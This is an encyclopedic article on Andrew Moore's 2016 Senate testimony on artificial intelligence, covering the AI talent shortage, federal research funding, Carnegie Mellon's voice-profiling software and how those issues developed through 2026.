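# Andrew Moore's 2016 Senate testimony at "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence" hearing

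## The hearing, its witnesses and Moore's account of AI

On 30 November 2016 Andrew Moore, dean of the School of Computer Science at Carnegie Mellon University, testified to a US Senate subcommittee at a hearing titled "The Dawn of Artificial Intelligence". Senator Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the hearing, called it the first that Congress had held on artificial intelligence (AI). Moore wanted the federal government to help train and keep more AI experts, pay for more research, and write regulations that would allow AI products to spread. The other witnesses were Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, Greg Brockman of OpenAI (then a non-profit research company), and Steve Chien of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

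The Senate Commerce Committee's Subcommittee on Space, Science, and Competitiveness held the hearing in the Russell Senate Office Building. The Senate had authorised a 2:30 p.m. start, according to the Congressional Record's *Authority for Committees to Meet* (2016). Gary Peters of Michigan was the subcommittee's ranking member, or senior Democrat. Its duties included oversight of NASA and the National Science Foundation, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Space, Science, and Competitiveness* page. The venue suited Moore because the foundation, to which his colleagues apply for grants, pays for a large part of American academic research in computer science, though other committees set its yearly budget.

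### The White House report and Cruz's opening

Seven weeks earlier, on 12 October, the Obama administration had published the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). The council coordinates science policy across federal agencies. Its staff held five public workshops and collected 161 written responses before finishing the report. Carnegie Mellon co-hosted the workshop on safety and control, where Horvitz gave a talk that he cites in his testimony, *Reflections on the Status and Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2016).

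The Senate Commerce Committee, the subcommittee's parent, cited the report's 23 recommendations and a companion plan for federally funded research when it announced the hearing in *Commerce Announces First Artificial Intelligence Hearing* (2016). Most of the recommendations were instructions to agencies. Those using AI for consequential decisions about individuals were to check that the systems worked and were fair, and the government was to finish a single policy on autonomous weapons. The council also wanted universities to teach ethics and safety alongside AI, and the profession to develop AI safety engineering into a mature field. On regulation, it advised starting from the existing rules for cars, aircraft and other products, and asking whether AI required changes to them.

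In his written testimony, Moore (2016) called the council's work "an excellent starting point" for choosing research areas. Brockman endorsed several of its recommendations by name. But Donald Trump had won the presidential election three weeks before the hearing, and the officials behind the report had only seven weeks left in office.

Cruz mentioned none of this in his opening statement. *Sen. Cruz Chairs First Congressional Hearing on Artificial Intelligence*, published by his office, contains the full text. He compared AI with the Industrial Revolution, Henry Ford's assembly line, flight and the internet. He cited self-driving cars, better speech recognition, IBM's Watson winning the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and IBM's Deep Blue beating the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 as proof that AI had moved from concept to reality. He also cited a prediction by the consulting firm Accenture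 that AI could double annual economic growth rates by 2035 and raise labour productivity by up to 40 percent, and one by the market research firm Forrester that investment in AI would grow by more than 300 percent in 2017. Cruz said that Congress would have to consider effects on work and privacy. He warned that losing the lead in AI to China, Russia or others would put the country at a technological disadvantage and could affect national security.

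Brockman and Moore both repeated the Accenture forecast in their written testimony, and Moore gave it as up to two extra percentage points of annual growth. Three statements that seem to agree on the size of AI's economic benefit therefore rest on one consultancy's projection. Moore at least added a warning that AI could widen inequality and threaten middle-income jobs. His footnote to that warning leads to a different Forrester forecast, which predicts a loss of 6 percent of jobs in five years.

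### Whether it was the first hearing on AI

Cruz said at the hearing, "This is the first congressional hearing on artificial intelligence." His office made the narrower claim that it was the first "focused solely" on AI. Route Fifty (2016), a news site for state and local officials, wrote only that it "was billed as" the first.

The closest precedent was a hearing six months earlier, on 25 May 2016, before the Joint Economic Committee, which has members from both chambers. It was printed as *The Transformative Impact of Robots and Automation* (2016). Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told the committee about deep learning systems that beat people at games people had invented. He expected a machine to become the world's best medical diagnostician fairly soon, if one was not already. Adam Keiper, of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, laid out three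 scenarios for the coming decades: change slow enough for the job market to absorb, change fast enough to cause severe disruption, and the arrival of something "utterly new", for which he mentioned the word superintelligence. Peters attended and talked about driverless cars. Cruz was also a member of the committee, but he is not listed among the senators who attended.

Keiper also reminded the committee, as eWeek reported, that one of its own subcommittees had covered similar ground in October 1955. Those sessions are in the Joint Committee on the Economic Report's *Automation and Technological Change* (1955). They came before the 1956 summer meeting at Dartmouth from which AI researchers date their field, so they are a weak counterexample. But AI had certainly come up by name in Congress long before Cruz's hearing. Dugan (2023), in *Congress Isn't Ready for the AI Revolution*, traces the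 first mention of AI in the Congressional Record to 1964, when Senator Hubert Humphrey marvelled at machines "that read, that remember, that improve their performance". In 1985 the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which then advised Congress, made AI one of four case studies in a review of research that House committees had requested.

The narrow version of the claim still holds, because the May 2016 hearing was about jobs and wages, with AI as one cause among several, and the 1985 document was a study. Cruz's own sentence is true only if a hearing on robots and automation does not count as one on AI, and a senator who had attended the May hearing might reasonably have objected. Cruz's witnesses in November built the technology, while the May witnesses, McAfee, Keiper and the labour economist Harry Holzer, studied its effects. This difference matters for what the November panel asked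 for.

### The witnesses

The committee had announced five witnesses, including Andrew Futreal, a professor of genomic medicine at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas. Cruz's office still named him among those invited when it reported on the hearing, but he almost certainly did not testify. The Computing Research Association (CRA), which represents academic computing departments and industrial laboratories, published an account the same day, *Senate Committee Examines the "Dawn of Artificial Intelligence"*, that listed four witnesses and omitted Futreal. Route Fifty also counted four. The committee's list had placed Futreal between Moore and Brockman, but Engadget's *US lead on AI will shrink without more funding and education* (2016) gave the speaking order as Horvitz, Moore, Brockman and Chien. The committee had marked its list "subject to change", and none of these outlets explained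 Futreal's absence, which left a panel made up entirely of people from computing.

Moore had spent three decades as a computer scientist. At university he had worked on machine learning (software that finds patterns in data instead of following rules written by hand) to help emergency-room doctors predict which illnesses they were about to see as weather and virus outbreaks changed. He then became a vice president at Google, where he was responsible for machine learning technology and worked on improving search. He told the senators in writing that the world produces 200,000 new dresses a day, and that search lets a small dressmaker find customers despite that volume. By 2016 he was running a school with more than 100 faculty and 1,000 students in AI research and education. So he had seen the competition for AI experts at both a company that hired professors and a university that lost them.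 His main request was for a comprehensive set of policies to win what he called the talent war, the international competition to hire and keep these experts. He had a stake in such policies as a dean and as a member of CRA's government affairs committee.

Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond. The committee and some of the press introduced him first as interim co-chair of the Partnership on AI, a new non-profit group for responsible AI research, but he wrote in the opening paragraph of his testimony that he was there for Microsoft. This is relevant to his recommendation that industry standards on ethics should "not impede innovation", since Microsoft was selling AI services, some of which he mentioned. His main request was for public investment in research, including research on the legal, economic and ethical consequences of AI.

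Brockman was co-founder and chief technology officer of OpenAI, whose chairmen were Sam Altman and Elon Musk. He asked the government above all to maintain or increase its funding of basic research, which studies general principles and methods and is not aimed at a particular product.

Chien led work on AI for spacecraft. He told the senators about a satellite that had been observing the Earth under AI control for a dozen years, and about the AI that Mars rovers use to navigate. Judging by the quotations in The Register's *American supremacy, space, liability, funding, openness* (2016), he argued for public support because exploring the solar system needs AI but offers "no clear financial motive".

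The Register reported that all four witnesses wanted the government to spend more on AI research. Their agreement is weaker evidence for that spending than it seems, because their employers benefit from it. Carnegie Mellon and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory depend on federal money, and Microsoft and OpenAI hire people trained with it. Brockman wrote candidly that companies like Google and Microsoft rely on technologies that came from "a small group of maverick academics". The witnesses may still have been right, but the senators heard from nobody who would have spent the money on something else.

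The Senate Commerce Committee published the full proceedings as *The dawn of artificial intelligence* (2017). Press accounts of the oral testimony sometimes differ. For example, CRA reported that Moore called for a million high-school students to train for the industry, while Engadget reported a million middle-school children. His twelve-page written testimony is longer and more precise, and in it he explained what he thought AI was.

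### Moore's picture of AI

Moore began with history that flattered his university. He wrote that AI started at Dartmouth in 1956, and that two of the four scientists who led the meeting, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, were on the Carnegie Mellon faculty. This is not quite right. The Dartmouth proposal, which Horvitz cites in a footnote, was written by John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon. Newell and Simon took part and brought an early program that proved theorems in logic, but they did not lead the meeting.

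His definition, which he took from the main American association of AI researchers, covers both the scientific study of the mechanisms behind thought and intelligent behaviour and the building of those mechanisms into machines. In practice he described AI as a way of getting from raw data to knowledge and from knowledge to action. He drew the parts of that process as a "stack", in which each layer depends on the ones beneath it. From the bottom up:

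- devices and hardware, which supply computing power and storage;
- a "data science kernel", the systems that handle very large amounts of data;
- machine learning, the algorithms that find patterns in the data;
- modelling, the statistical methods that turn those patterns into predictions about how some real system will behave;
- decision support, the software that assembles facts, works out the state of things and evaluates possible actions.

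One of Moore's examples of a real system was the US Customs service deciding which cargo to inspect. Mapped onto the stack, the two lowest layers would hold and process the shipping records, machine learning would find what smuggled consignments have in common, a model would estimate the risk for each new container, and decision support would tell an officer which ones to open. Moore wrote that he meant the diagram to show every area in which research had to continue. It is therefore also an argument for funding all five layers, since a government that paid only for machine learning would, on this view, be neglecting the other four.

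Two kinds of application sit at the top of the stack, autonomous systems and cognitive assistants. An autonomous system has to make low-level decisions by itself, usually because there is no time or no way to ask anyone. Moore's examples were a car with half a second to react to a collision and a group of satellites that has lost contact with the ground and must decide what to observe while protecting its sensors from attack. A cognitive assistant works with a person. A simple example is a phone giving directions to a dental appointment, and a harder one is a robot arm controlled by a wheelchair user with a high spinal cord injury. Moore expected work "in close synergy with humans" to be the dominant pattern, partly because he thought AI systems might always have limitations. That expectation shaped his views on jobs, because if most AI assists people, most workers need new skills more than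 new occupations.

Moore's longest example of an AI assistant was software that profiled people from their voices alone, including their physical appearance, their background and where they were calling from. A Carnegie Mellon team led by Rita Singh was building it, and US Coast Guard investigators had used it on hoax Mayday calls. Moore wrote that the descriptions were accurate enough "to enable significant success" in the investigations, and that the team hoped one day to construct physically accurate holograms of speakers. He gave no error rates, so readers cannot tell how often the software described the wrong person. In his testimony to the same hearing, Horvitz listed the private facts that a machine can infer from "seemingly innocuous data" among the problems that AI raises, and a voice recording seems to be an example of such data. Moore presented the voice software as a success and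 discussed privacy separately, as a research topic.

Why hold a hearing in 2016 at all? Moore's answer was that two breakthroughs in the previous five years had brought AI to an inflection point. The first was data. He put the world's digital data at nearly 1.3 zettabytes, or 1.3 trillion gigabytes, though his footnote is to a newspaper article about yearly internet traffic, so the figure probably measures data sent and not data held. The second was deep learning, which is machine learning with many-layered neural networks. (The layers are what "deep" refers to. Moore told the senators that it referred to the methods' ability to generate new abstractions from data, which is closer to a description of what the layers do.)

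Horvitz's version is fuller and probably better. He also put data first, but he added cheaper storage, a dramatic increase in computing power and thirty years of work on reasoning under uncertainty. Moore's testimony mentions computing power only as the bottom layer of the stack. Deep neural networks were decades old, Horvitz noted, but about seven years earlier researchers had found that they became surprisingly accurate when trained on enough data. This makes Moore's two breakthroughs look more like one. Brockman said that a team of academics set off the boom in 2012 by winning ImageNet, a public image-recognition contest, with a neural network. Most people in the field would name the same event.

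Moore wrote that deep learning created the potential to go beyond narrow AI, meaning systems built for one task, to general AI that could take on a wide range of complex tasks. He offered no date, but Brockman thought the move had already begun. The National Science and Technology Council had judged it "very unlikely" that machines would show broad intelligence comparable to a human's within 20 years, though that is a more demanding standard than Moore's. At the hearing, Moore spoke more bluntly about the systems of the day, calling them "idiot savants", according to both CRA and The Register. The Register also quotes him as saying they were "only able to search the space we prescribe really well".

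## Training and keeping AI experts

AI systems could search only the space that people defined for them, and Moore thought the United States had far too few people who could do that work. At least a year before the hearing, Reese (2015), in *A Powerful Look at the Future of AI*, quoted him on an "incredible shortage" of people with the necessary mathematics, statistics and computer science. At the hearing he said that the talent war kept him awake at night, according to Route Fifty, and The Hill's *Overnight Tech* reported that he called the hiring situation "unsustainable".

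### How the talent war works

Moore began his written argument by stating that a computer science graduate with expert-level AI training adds between $5 million and $10 million to a company's bottom line. Such people are rare because they need an unusual gift for logic, mathematics and large-scale software, and must also complete demanding training in subjects ranging from robotics and security to ethics and advanced probability. Companies therefore bid for them "from Beijing to Boston to Pittsburgh to Paris".

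Companies also bid for professors. Moore said industry was offering academics start-up packages of two to three million dollars, The Register reported, while colleagues of his who were using AI to build better prosthetic hands struggled to fund their work. He credited North American professors and their students with self-driving cars, deep learning and most other recent advances, and wrote that these professors train thousands of AI experts a year. If too many of them left, the supply would "dry up". Each departure would also make experts scarcer and raise the offer to the next professor. In 2015 Uber hired about 40 people from the robotics engineering centre at Moore's own university, Carnegie Mellon, the Wall Street Journal reported at the time. Moore did not mention this in his written testimony.

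The $5 to $10 million figure has no published source. Moore footnoted his economic forecasts, but for this number he cited only his "experience in a leading technology company". He did not say whether the figure covered a year or a career, or how anyone had measured it. One good engineer at Google might well be worth that much, because a tiny improvement to search reaches an enormous number of users, but the same engineer would probably add far less at a hospital or a small manufacturer. The bidding for experts suggests that companies thought they were worth more than they cost, but it gives little indication of how much more.

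The figure also makes Moore's request for public help harder to defend, since companies might be expected to pay to train experts worth millions each. The best answer is in the second half of his argument. A company that hires a professor keeps the gains, while students lose the teaching and other employers lose the graduates they might have hired. Some of those employers are public. *U.S. Needs To Train More AI Experts To Stave Off Global Competitors* (Spice, 2016), the university's own account of the hearing, reports that Moore wanted more experts to work in veterans' hospitals and on systems that protect soldiers.

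Brockman saw this movement between universities and industry more favorably. He cited Moore as saying that 10 to 20 percent of the staff Moore hires will take leave to work in industry or found a company. Brockman presented this as a strength, because companies learn the latest methods and universities learn which problems matter. Moore partly agreed. He wrote that Carnegie Mellon faculty, "typically on leave", held leading positions at Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and he asked for federal research strategies that would encourage professors to move back and forth throughout their careers. So his complaint was about professors who leave and do not return, but he gave the senators no figures on how many had done so.

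### What Moore asked for

Moore suggested "star grants", multi-year awards that would pay the top 100 established researchers to stay in academic research. He said some competitor countries already had them. He also wanted more AI fellowships for graduate students, and more long, broad research awards so that a professor could support a student through an entire degree. Moore, who had himself come from England with a Cambridge doctorate, asked that the United States stay able to attract people from abroad to study, work and start companies. He praised a new federal education law that emphasised computer science in schools, and described a project in which volunteer computer scientists help Pittsburgh teachers bring computing into their lessons.

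Moore's most quoted request, to train a million students for the industry, is not in his written testimony. The university and CRA both say he meant high-school students. Engadget reported middle-school students instead, probably because of his answer to Senator John Thune, the chairman of the full committee. When Thune asked how to win the talent war, Moore replied that it began in middle school, with mathematics and science.

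Engadget adds that perhaps 1 percent of the million students would stay in AI, and that even 400 experts at the level of the witnesses would be too few for the work. Moore was most likely making two separate points, since 1 percent of a million is 10,000, not 400. Engadget paraphrased both figures, and neither CRA nor the university repeated them.

If 10,000 is the right number, Moore's estimate of what each expert is worth to employers implies a total of $50 billion to $100 billion. That is too high, since experts would command less as they became less rare. Moore gave no cost or deadline for training the million, and he did not say what the 990,000 who drifted away would do instead.

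Brockman also wanted more AI academics, but his proposal was smaller and more practical. He suggested that the National Science Foundation change its rules so that people working on federal academic grants could earn more competitive salaries. He was the only one of the three to treat the make-up of the field as a problem in its own right. He wrote that most AI researchers had degrees in computer science, mathematics or neuroscience, and that most were men. He proposed grants to bring in lawyers, farming experts and philosophers.

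Horvitz was more concerned with the rest of the workforce. He wrote of an "urgent need" to train and retrain workers, and warned that a skills gap would widen the income gap, with women, young people and rural communities most at risk. He called for finding out which skills employers wanted, then for government investment in retraining, basic skills and certificates. He cited more than five million unfilled jobs as a sign of a workforce deficit, but this is weak evidence because people changing jobs leaves any large economy with millions of vacancies at any moment.

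### Professors, pay and Moore's own departure

Moore was right that AI experts were moving toward industry. In 2011, about 41 percent of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went to industry and about 41 percent to academia. By 2022, industry took 70.7 percent and academia 20 percent, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2024*, which used CRA's annual survey. Moore also hoped that experts would move back from industry to academia, but the share of new AI faculty who came from industry fell from 13 percent in 2019 to 7 percent in 2022.

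According to the 2021 edition of the same index, 42 AI professors left North American universities for industry in 2018 and 33 in 2019. Carnegie Mellon had lost 16 since 2004, more than any other university. In *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship* (2024), the economists Michael Gofman and Zhao Jin found that after such departures, students at the affected universities founded fewer AI start-ups and raised less money for them. This is the best evidence for the middle step in Moore's argument, though start-ups are only one measure of what students learn.

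The number of graduates kept growing, however, from about 64,000 bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences at American universities in 2015–16 to about 108,000 in 2021–22, according to the National Center for Education Statistics. Most of those graduates were not experts in Moore's sense, but the increase shows that the universities expanded despite departures on this scale.

Moore soon left academia for industry himself, after warning senators about such departures. In August 2018 Carnegie Mellon announced that he would step down as dean, and a month later Google named him head of AI at its cloud division. He replaced Fei-Fei Li, whose move from Stanford The Register had used in 2016 as its latest example of industry poaching from universities. Li went back to Stanford, the kind of return to academia that Moore had recommended. Moore had never blamed individuals for accepting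 better offers, so it would be unfair to call his own move hypocritical. He left Google in early 2023, founded a company in Pittsburgh called Lovelace AI and became an adviser on AI to US Central Command, the military headquarters for the Middle East.

The two to three million dollars that Moore mentioned now looks small. In June 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. That August the New York Times reported that Meta had raised its offer to Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, from about $125 million to about $250 million over four years. Deitke had left a doctoral programme at the University of Washington. No federal grant could match such an offer, but Moore wanted his star grants to "inspire" researchers to stay as much as to pay them.

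Four months after the hearing, Canada's 2017 budget put C$125 million into a national AI strategy that included research chairs to attract and keep leading academics. More than 100 researchers have since held one. The US government created no equivalent on that scale for individual AI researchers. Its main general programme for graduate students, the National Science Foundation's graduate research fellowships, offered 1,000 awards in April 2025, about half the previous year's number, and then added 500 in June.

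### Schools and visas

By a crude count, the country may have reached Moore's million. In 2024 the education non-profit Code.org reported that 60 percent of public high schools offered a basic computer science course and that 6.4 percent of public high-school students were taking one. With roughly 15 million such students, that is about a million a year. But students who take an introductory course are still far from ready to join the AI industry. Programmes for the most gifted students, from whom Moore's rare experts would come, have been much smaller. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that wants Congress to revive the National Science Foundation's Young Scholars Program, notes that the programme began in 1988 with $3.7 million and served only about 18,000 students.

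In April 2025 President Trump signed an order creating a White House task force on AI education and a national AI competition for students. This was close to what Moore had in mind, but by 2026 much of the argument had moved from teaching children about AI to protecting them from it. The topics of a Senate hearing on AI in schools that June included privacy, bias, mental health and chatbot companions, according to ACTE (2026), the association for career and technical education. Senator Chris Murphy told one of the witnesses that he liked AI as a tool for teachers but objected to "unleashing it on kids as guinea pigs", according to the Office of Senator Murphy. In September New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts, announced bans on student use of generative AI, Education Week reported. New York's ban covers elementary and middle school students, the age group in which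 Moore thought the talent war began. The bans do not rule out his plan, because a school can teach children how AI works without letting them use a chatbot.

Recent changes in visa policy have made it harder to recruit AI experts from abroad. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told agencies to make it easier for these experts to come and stay, but Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. In September 2025 Trump imposed a $100,000 fee, initially for a year, on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, for people outside the country. The fee is minor for a laboratory that offers nine-figure pay packages but significant for a university hiring a junior professor, so it puts the employers Moore was trying to protect at a further disadvantage. The number of new international students at American colleges fell by 17 percent that autumn, according to a survey by the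 Institute of International Education. Moore had written that graduate students "are central to our research leadership", and many of those in computer science come from abroad.

### Truck drivers and young programmers

At the 2016 hearing, Senator Bill Nelson of Florida asked what would happen to workers if a whole occupation disappeared. The country had just been through an election about lost jobs, he said, and maybe truck drivers did not want to train to work on a computer. Riley reports in *Congress Wonders What'll Happen When the Robots Take Our Jobs* that Moore found it "interesting" that everyone was so concerned about jobs when there was such a gap in AI skills. This hardly answers Nelson, because openings for machine learning engineers don't help a driver who does not want to become one.

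Moore had a better reply, though he seems to have given it before the question came up. Spice reports that he ended his testimony by encouraging technologies "that help us accomplish more in our jobs rather than eliminating those jobs". In his written testimony, he said that existing programmes either moved people into new careers or taught them to run one particular machine, and that neither would suit an economy in which AI affected most industries. Workers would need to understand data and work alongside advanced machines, but would not need a computer science degree. He wanted them involved in AI research from the start, and expected AI tutors to tailor training to each person. All of this assumes that workers' jobs will still exist. Moore offered no plan for drivers replaced by self-driving trucks, and Futurism's *The Dawn of AI* observed that the hearing did not touch much on concrete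 solutions.

Ten years on, most truckers still have their jobs. Aurora began running trucks without drivers between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, but the Bureau of Labor Statistics had counted about 2.2 million heavy-truck drivers the year before. The Teamsters' president, Sean O'Brien, still raised the worry at a later congressional hearing on trucking, asking of 3.5 million drivers, "where do they go and what do they do?", as Citizen Portal reported. Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution gave Congress a fuller answer than Moore had in *Less Hype, More Help* (2026), his testimony to the successor of Cruz's old subcommittee. He proposed visa reform, AI training through employers, benefits that workers keep when they change jobs, and temporary income support for those whom AI displaces, according to Brookings' *How the U.S. can maintain its edge in AI* (2026).

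Hardly anyone at the 2016 hearing was worried about the job prospects of young people with technical skills. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The youngest of the high-school students Moore wanted to train in 2016 would now be 24, which puts them in that age group. The Banque de France reported in October, in *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, that permanent hiring of the young had fallen more in exposed occupations, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics in November. Youth hiring in Canada also fell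 in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was at least partly responsible. The evidence is too mixed to say that AI is shutting young people out of work, but it is bad news for anyone who assumed that technical training would lead to a secure job.

The shortage Moore forecast clearly still exists at the very top, even though AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Otherwise, Meta would not have offered a quarter of a billion dollars for one researcher. Brockman's broader claim, that industry's demand for people with AI training was "insatiable" and would only increase, is harder to defend for beginners. Moore's testimony treated beginners and experts as part of one pipeline, in which a large intake of students yields a small number of experts. That still makes sense if companies hire enough beginners for some to become experts, but if they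 leave the beginners' work to AI, training a million students will not by itself produce the 10,000 experts.

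## Federal money for AI research

Moore told the senators that professors were leaving universities both for company pay and because research grants were getting harder to win. CRA reported that federal investment in basic research was the recommendation the senators heard most often that afternoon. Moore's written testimony lists several projects for the money but gives no total or individual costs.

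### The projects on Moore's list

Moore began by calling for "a science of safety, dependability, and trust for AI systems", because the usual ways of checking software do not fully work on systems that learn. Engineers normally test a program, or prove mathematically that it meets its specification, and the result holds until someone changes the program. A system that keeps learning keeps changing, so if a self-driving car's software adjusts to last month's driving, a test from two months ago was run on a different version. Moore asked for money for new verification methods and test beds. He also wanted lawyers and social scientists to work with computer scientists on privacy and ethics. Carnegie Mellon was starting an initiative on these issues with a gift from the law firm K&L Gates.

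Horvitz gave more detail on what such a science might contain. One approach was to prove limits on a system's behaviour beforehand and also monitor it while it runs. Another came from control theory, the mathematics of keeping machines stable, and would keep the chance of failure below a stated level as long as the designers' assumptions about the world were right. Because those assumptions can be wrong, he also wanted research on systems that respond sensibly to "unknown unknowns", situations that nobody modelled.

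Moore also asked for research on human-computer interaction. His examples were factory systems that can pass a task from worker to machine and systems that help when an operator has too much to handle.

His most ambitious project was the Open Knowledge Network, or TOkeN, which people from agencies, universities and industry were already discussing. It would be a public store of facts in a form that software could use directly, linked so that a program could follow a path from a gene to a disease to a drug. Moore wanted it to hold "every known concept" in fields from science and medicine to business. He compared the separate databases of 2016 to the disconnected computer networks of the early 1980s, and thought "a relatively limited investment" would join them as the internet had joined the networks. But TOkeN was a much harder project, because its builders would have had to agree on what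 the data meant, while the internet only had to carry data between machines.

Finally, he wanted grand challenges, which are public contests with a difficult, measurable goal, in education, manufacturing and rural economic opportunity. Brockman gave the best evidence for them. In 2004 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a 150-mile race for self-driving cars in the Mojave Desert, and the best car drove seven miles. Three years later, six of eleven teams finished a course in an urban setting. Carnegie Mellon had built both the best car of 2004 and the winner in 2007, so Moore's enthusiasm is understandable. But a contest to improve a rural economy would be harder to judge than a race, because the results would take years to measure and the losing teams would probably dispute them.

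### Describing people from their voices

To show that federal money pays off, Moore cited Carnegie Mellon software that profiled hoax callers, which he said was built on more than 20 years of federally funded research. *Profiling Hoax Callers* (Singh, Keshet and Hovy, 2016) acknowledges a grant from the Department of Homeland Security and explains how the software works. It cuts a recording into very short pieces of speech and measures each one. For example, it measures the milliseconds between the release of a consonant such as T and the moment the vocal cords start to vibrate, a gap that speakers cannot control even when they disguise their voices. The software then estimates traits such as height from the sounds that predicted them best in recordings of people whose details the researchers knew.

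A separate analysis covers the caller's surroundings. Echoes give clues to the size of the room, and engines and fans have recognisable sounds. Equipment plugged into the mains also picks up a faint hum, whose frequency varies over time in a pattern that various agencies record. Matching the hum to these records can date a recording to within seconds. If there is no hum, the caller may be using a battery, perhaps on a boat.

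The Coast Guard was impressed. According to Soundings, Singh estimated one caller's height and weight from the single word "mayday" and said the caller was a native speaker, probably in a warehouse with an electric fan. Government Technology's *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Voice Forensics Helps Coast Guard with Hoax Calls* described the practical result more modestly than Moore did, saying the work had brought investigators closer to catching a few serial callers. Singh told Professional Mariner to think of "describing" callers, not identifying them.

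Six months before the hearing, Singh and her co-authors also wrote that "none of the problems mentioned in this paper are fully solved". One difficulty was radio transmission, which in their example had removed everything below 240 hertz, including the basic pitch of most men's and women's voices.

Independent research suggests that some of these traits are much easier to hear than others. In *Comparing accuracy in voice-based assessments of biological speaker traits across speech types* (2023), Sorokowski, Groyecka-Bernard and colleagues played recordings of 208 people to 1,561 listeners. The listeners judged sex correctly 95 percent of the time from a single vowel and 99 percent from a paragraph, and they also judged age well. But true height explained at most 12 percent of the variation in height guesses within each sex, and true weight explained at most 18 percent of the variation in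 weight guesses.

Software gains little from hearing a speaker's voice when it estimates height, although a machine might hear what people miss and Moore did write of "superhuman capabilities". In *HeightCeleb*, Kacprzak and Kowalczyk (2024) built a program whose estimates were off by about 4.8 centimetres on average, compared with about 5.3 for simply guessing the average height for the speaker's sex. Three earlier programs did no better overall. The speakers also had no reason to disguise their voices. The limit may lie in the human body, since neither pitch nor resonance explains much of the difference in size among people of the same sex, according to *Volitional exaggeration of body size through fundamental and formant frequency modulation*.

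Predicting a face from a voice is harder still. The pictures that *Speech2Face* (2019) generated from short clips of speech matched the speakers' age, sex and ethnicity but looked "somewhat like average faces". Li, Wen and colleagues, including Singh, then collected voice recordings and three-dimensional face scans from 1,026 people for *Rethinking Voice-Face Correlation* (2023). They tested which facial measurements a program could predict better from the voice than by guessing the average, and found only a few.

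Given this evidence, the holograms that Moore's team hoped to build look very unlikely. Investigators could plausibly use the software to learn a caller's sex, rough age and surroundings, and the sound of a warehouse fan would be useful evidence against someone who claims to be sinking. The physical descriptions that Moore emphasised are the least credible part. George Mason University's *Profiling hoax callers* (2025) still described the system as a prototype. Ordinary speech recognition would have been a safer example for Moore, since DARPA had paid Carnegie Mellon to work on it since the 1970s and every senator had it on their phone.

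### Brockman's estimate

Brockman, the witness who gave figures, wrote that the government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI-related research in 2015, citing the National Science and Technology Council. He also cited Jason Furman, President Obama's chief economist, who put the best level of spending on basic research for society at two to four times the actual level. Applied to the 2015 figure, that would be $2.2 billion to $4.4 billion a year, though Brockman did not make this calculation himself.

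That range is questionable. The multiple is an average for research in general, while the $1.1 billion included applied work. The same range appears in a 1998 estimate by the economists Charles Jones and John Williams, which covered all research and development, by companies as well as government. If the range came from there, applying it to the federal share alone is a mistake.

Economists expect companies to spend too little on basic research because rivals can use the results. Brockman told the senators that Facebook, Google and Microsoft were doing basic AI research and "publishing everything they discover", which would make the shortfall smaller in AI than in the average field. But he also wrote that a basic advance in AI could lead to new products within months, so each extra dollar might have been worth more. Nobody at the hearing tried to work out which effect was larger.

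### Targets and budgets

Federal spending has since reached Brockman's range. The government spent roughly $3.3 billion on AI research outside defence in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. That is three times the 2015 figure, or a little over twice after adjusting for inflation. Some of the growth is probably relabelling, since agencies have had an incentive to call their work AI.

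Congress had set out to do more with the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law on 1 January 2021 as part of the annual defence bill. The act authorised about $6.5 billion over five years, most of it for the National Science Foundation. It also created a White House office to coordinate AI research and gave a legal basis to a network of national AI research institutes. But an authorisation only sets a limit on funding, and Congress has to provide the money through separate spending bills each year.

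Two months later the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), which Congress had created in 2018, published its final report. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) lists three of Cruz's four witnesses, Moore, Horvitz and Chien, among the commission's 15 members. Inside Defense reported that the Defense Department had chosen Moore. He had moved to Google by the time he joined the commission.

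The commission wanted civilian AI research spending to double every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026. That meant five doublings from a starting point of about $1 billion, according to Research Professional News' *Academics, industry and officials say $1bn annual public funding should be $32bn*. The American Institute of Physics reported that the commission also wanted $8 billion a year for AI research at the Defense Department by 2025. Together these make $40 billion, presumably the sum that the commission called a "modest down payment," according to The Washington Times (2021).

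Federal spending did not come close to this. The target for 2025 was $16 billion, about five times what the government spent. Spending had been flat at around $3.3 billion a year for four years, according to the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, even though the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 had authorised large increases for science. Universities probably could not have used $32 billion well, because they would have had to hire thousands of researchers within five years, during the talent war that Moore described.

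The National Science Foundation, the agency that matters most to Moore's colleagues, has done worse than the AI total suggests. In 2025 it cancelled more than 1,500 grants, and the Trump administration proposed cutting its 2026 budget from about $9 billion to $3.9 billion while keeping AI research funding level. Congress refused and in January 2026 gave it $8.75 billion, about half of what the 2022 act had authorised for the year. After inflation, that is also less than the foundation had when Moore testified. Its 2016 budget of $7.5 billion would be worth more than $10 billion today. Protecting AI while cutting everything else would not have given Moore what he wanted, because he thought AI experts needed mathematics, statistics and much else that the foundation funds under other headings.

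Moore hoped states would add their own money, as Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and Michigan had done when each committed $1 billion or more to the life sciences. New York has come closest with Empire AI, a shared computing centre for its universities that began in 2024 with about $400 million in public and private funds.

### What the money bought

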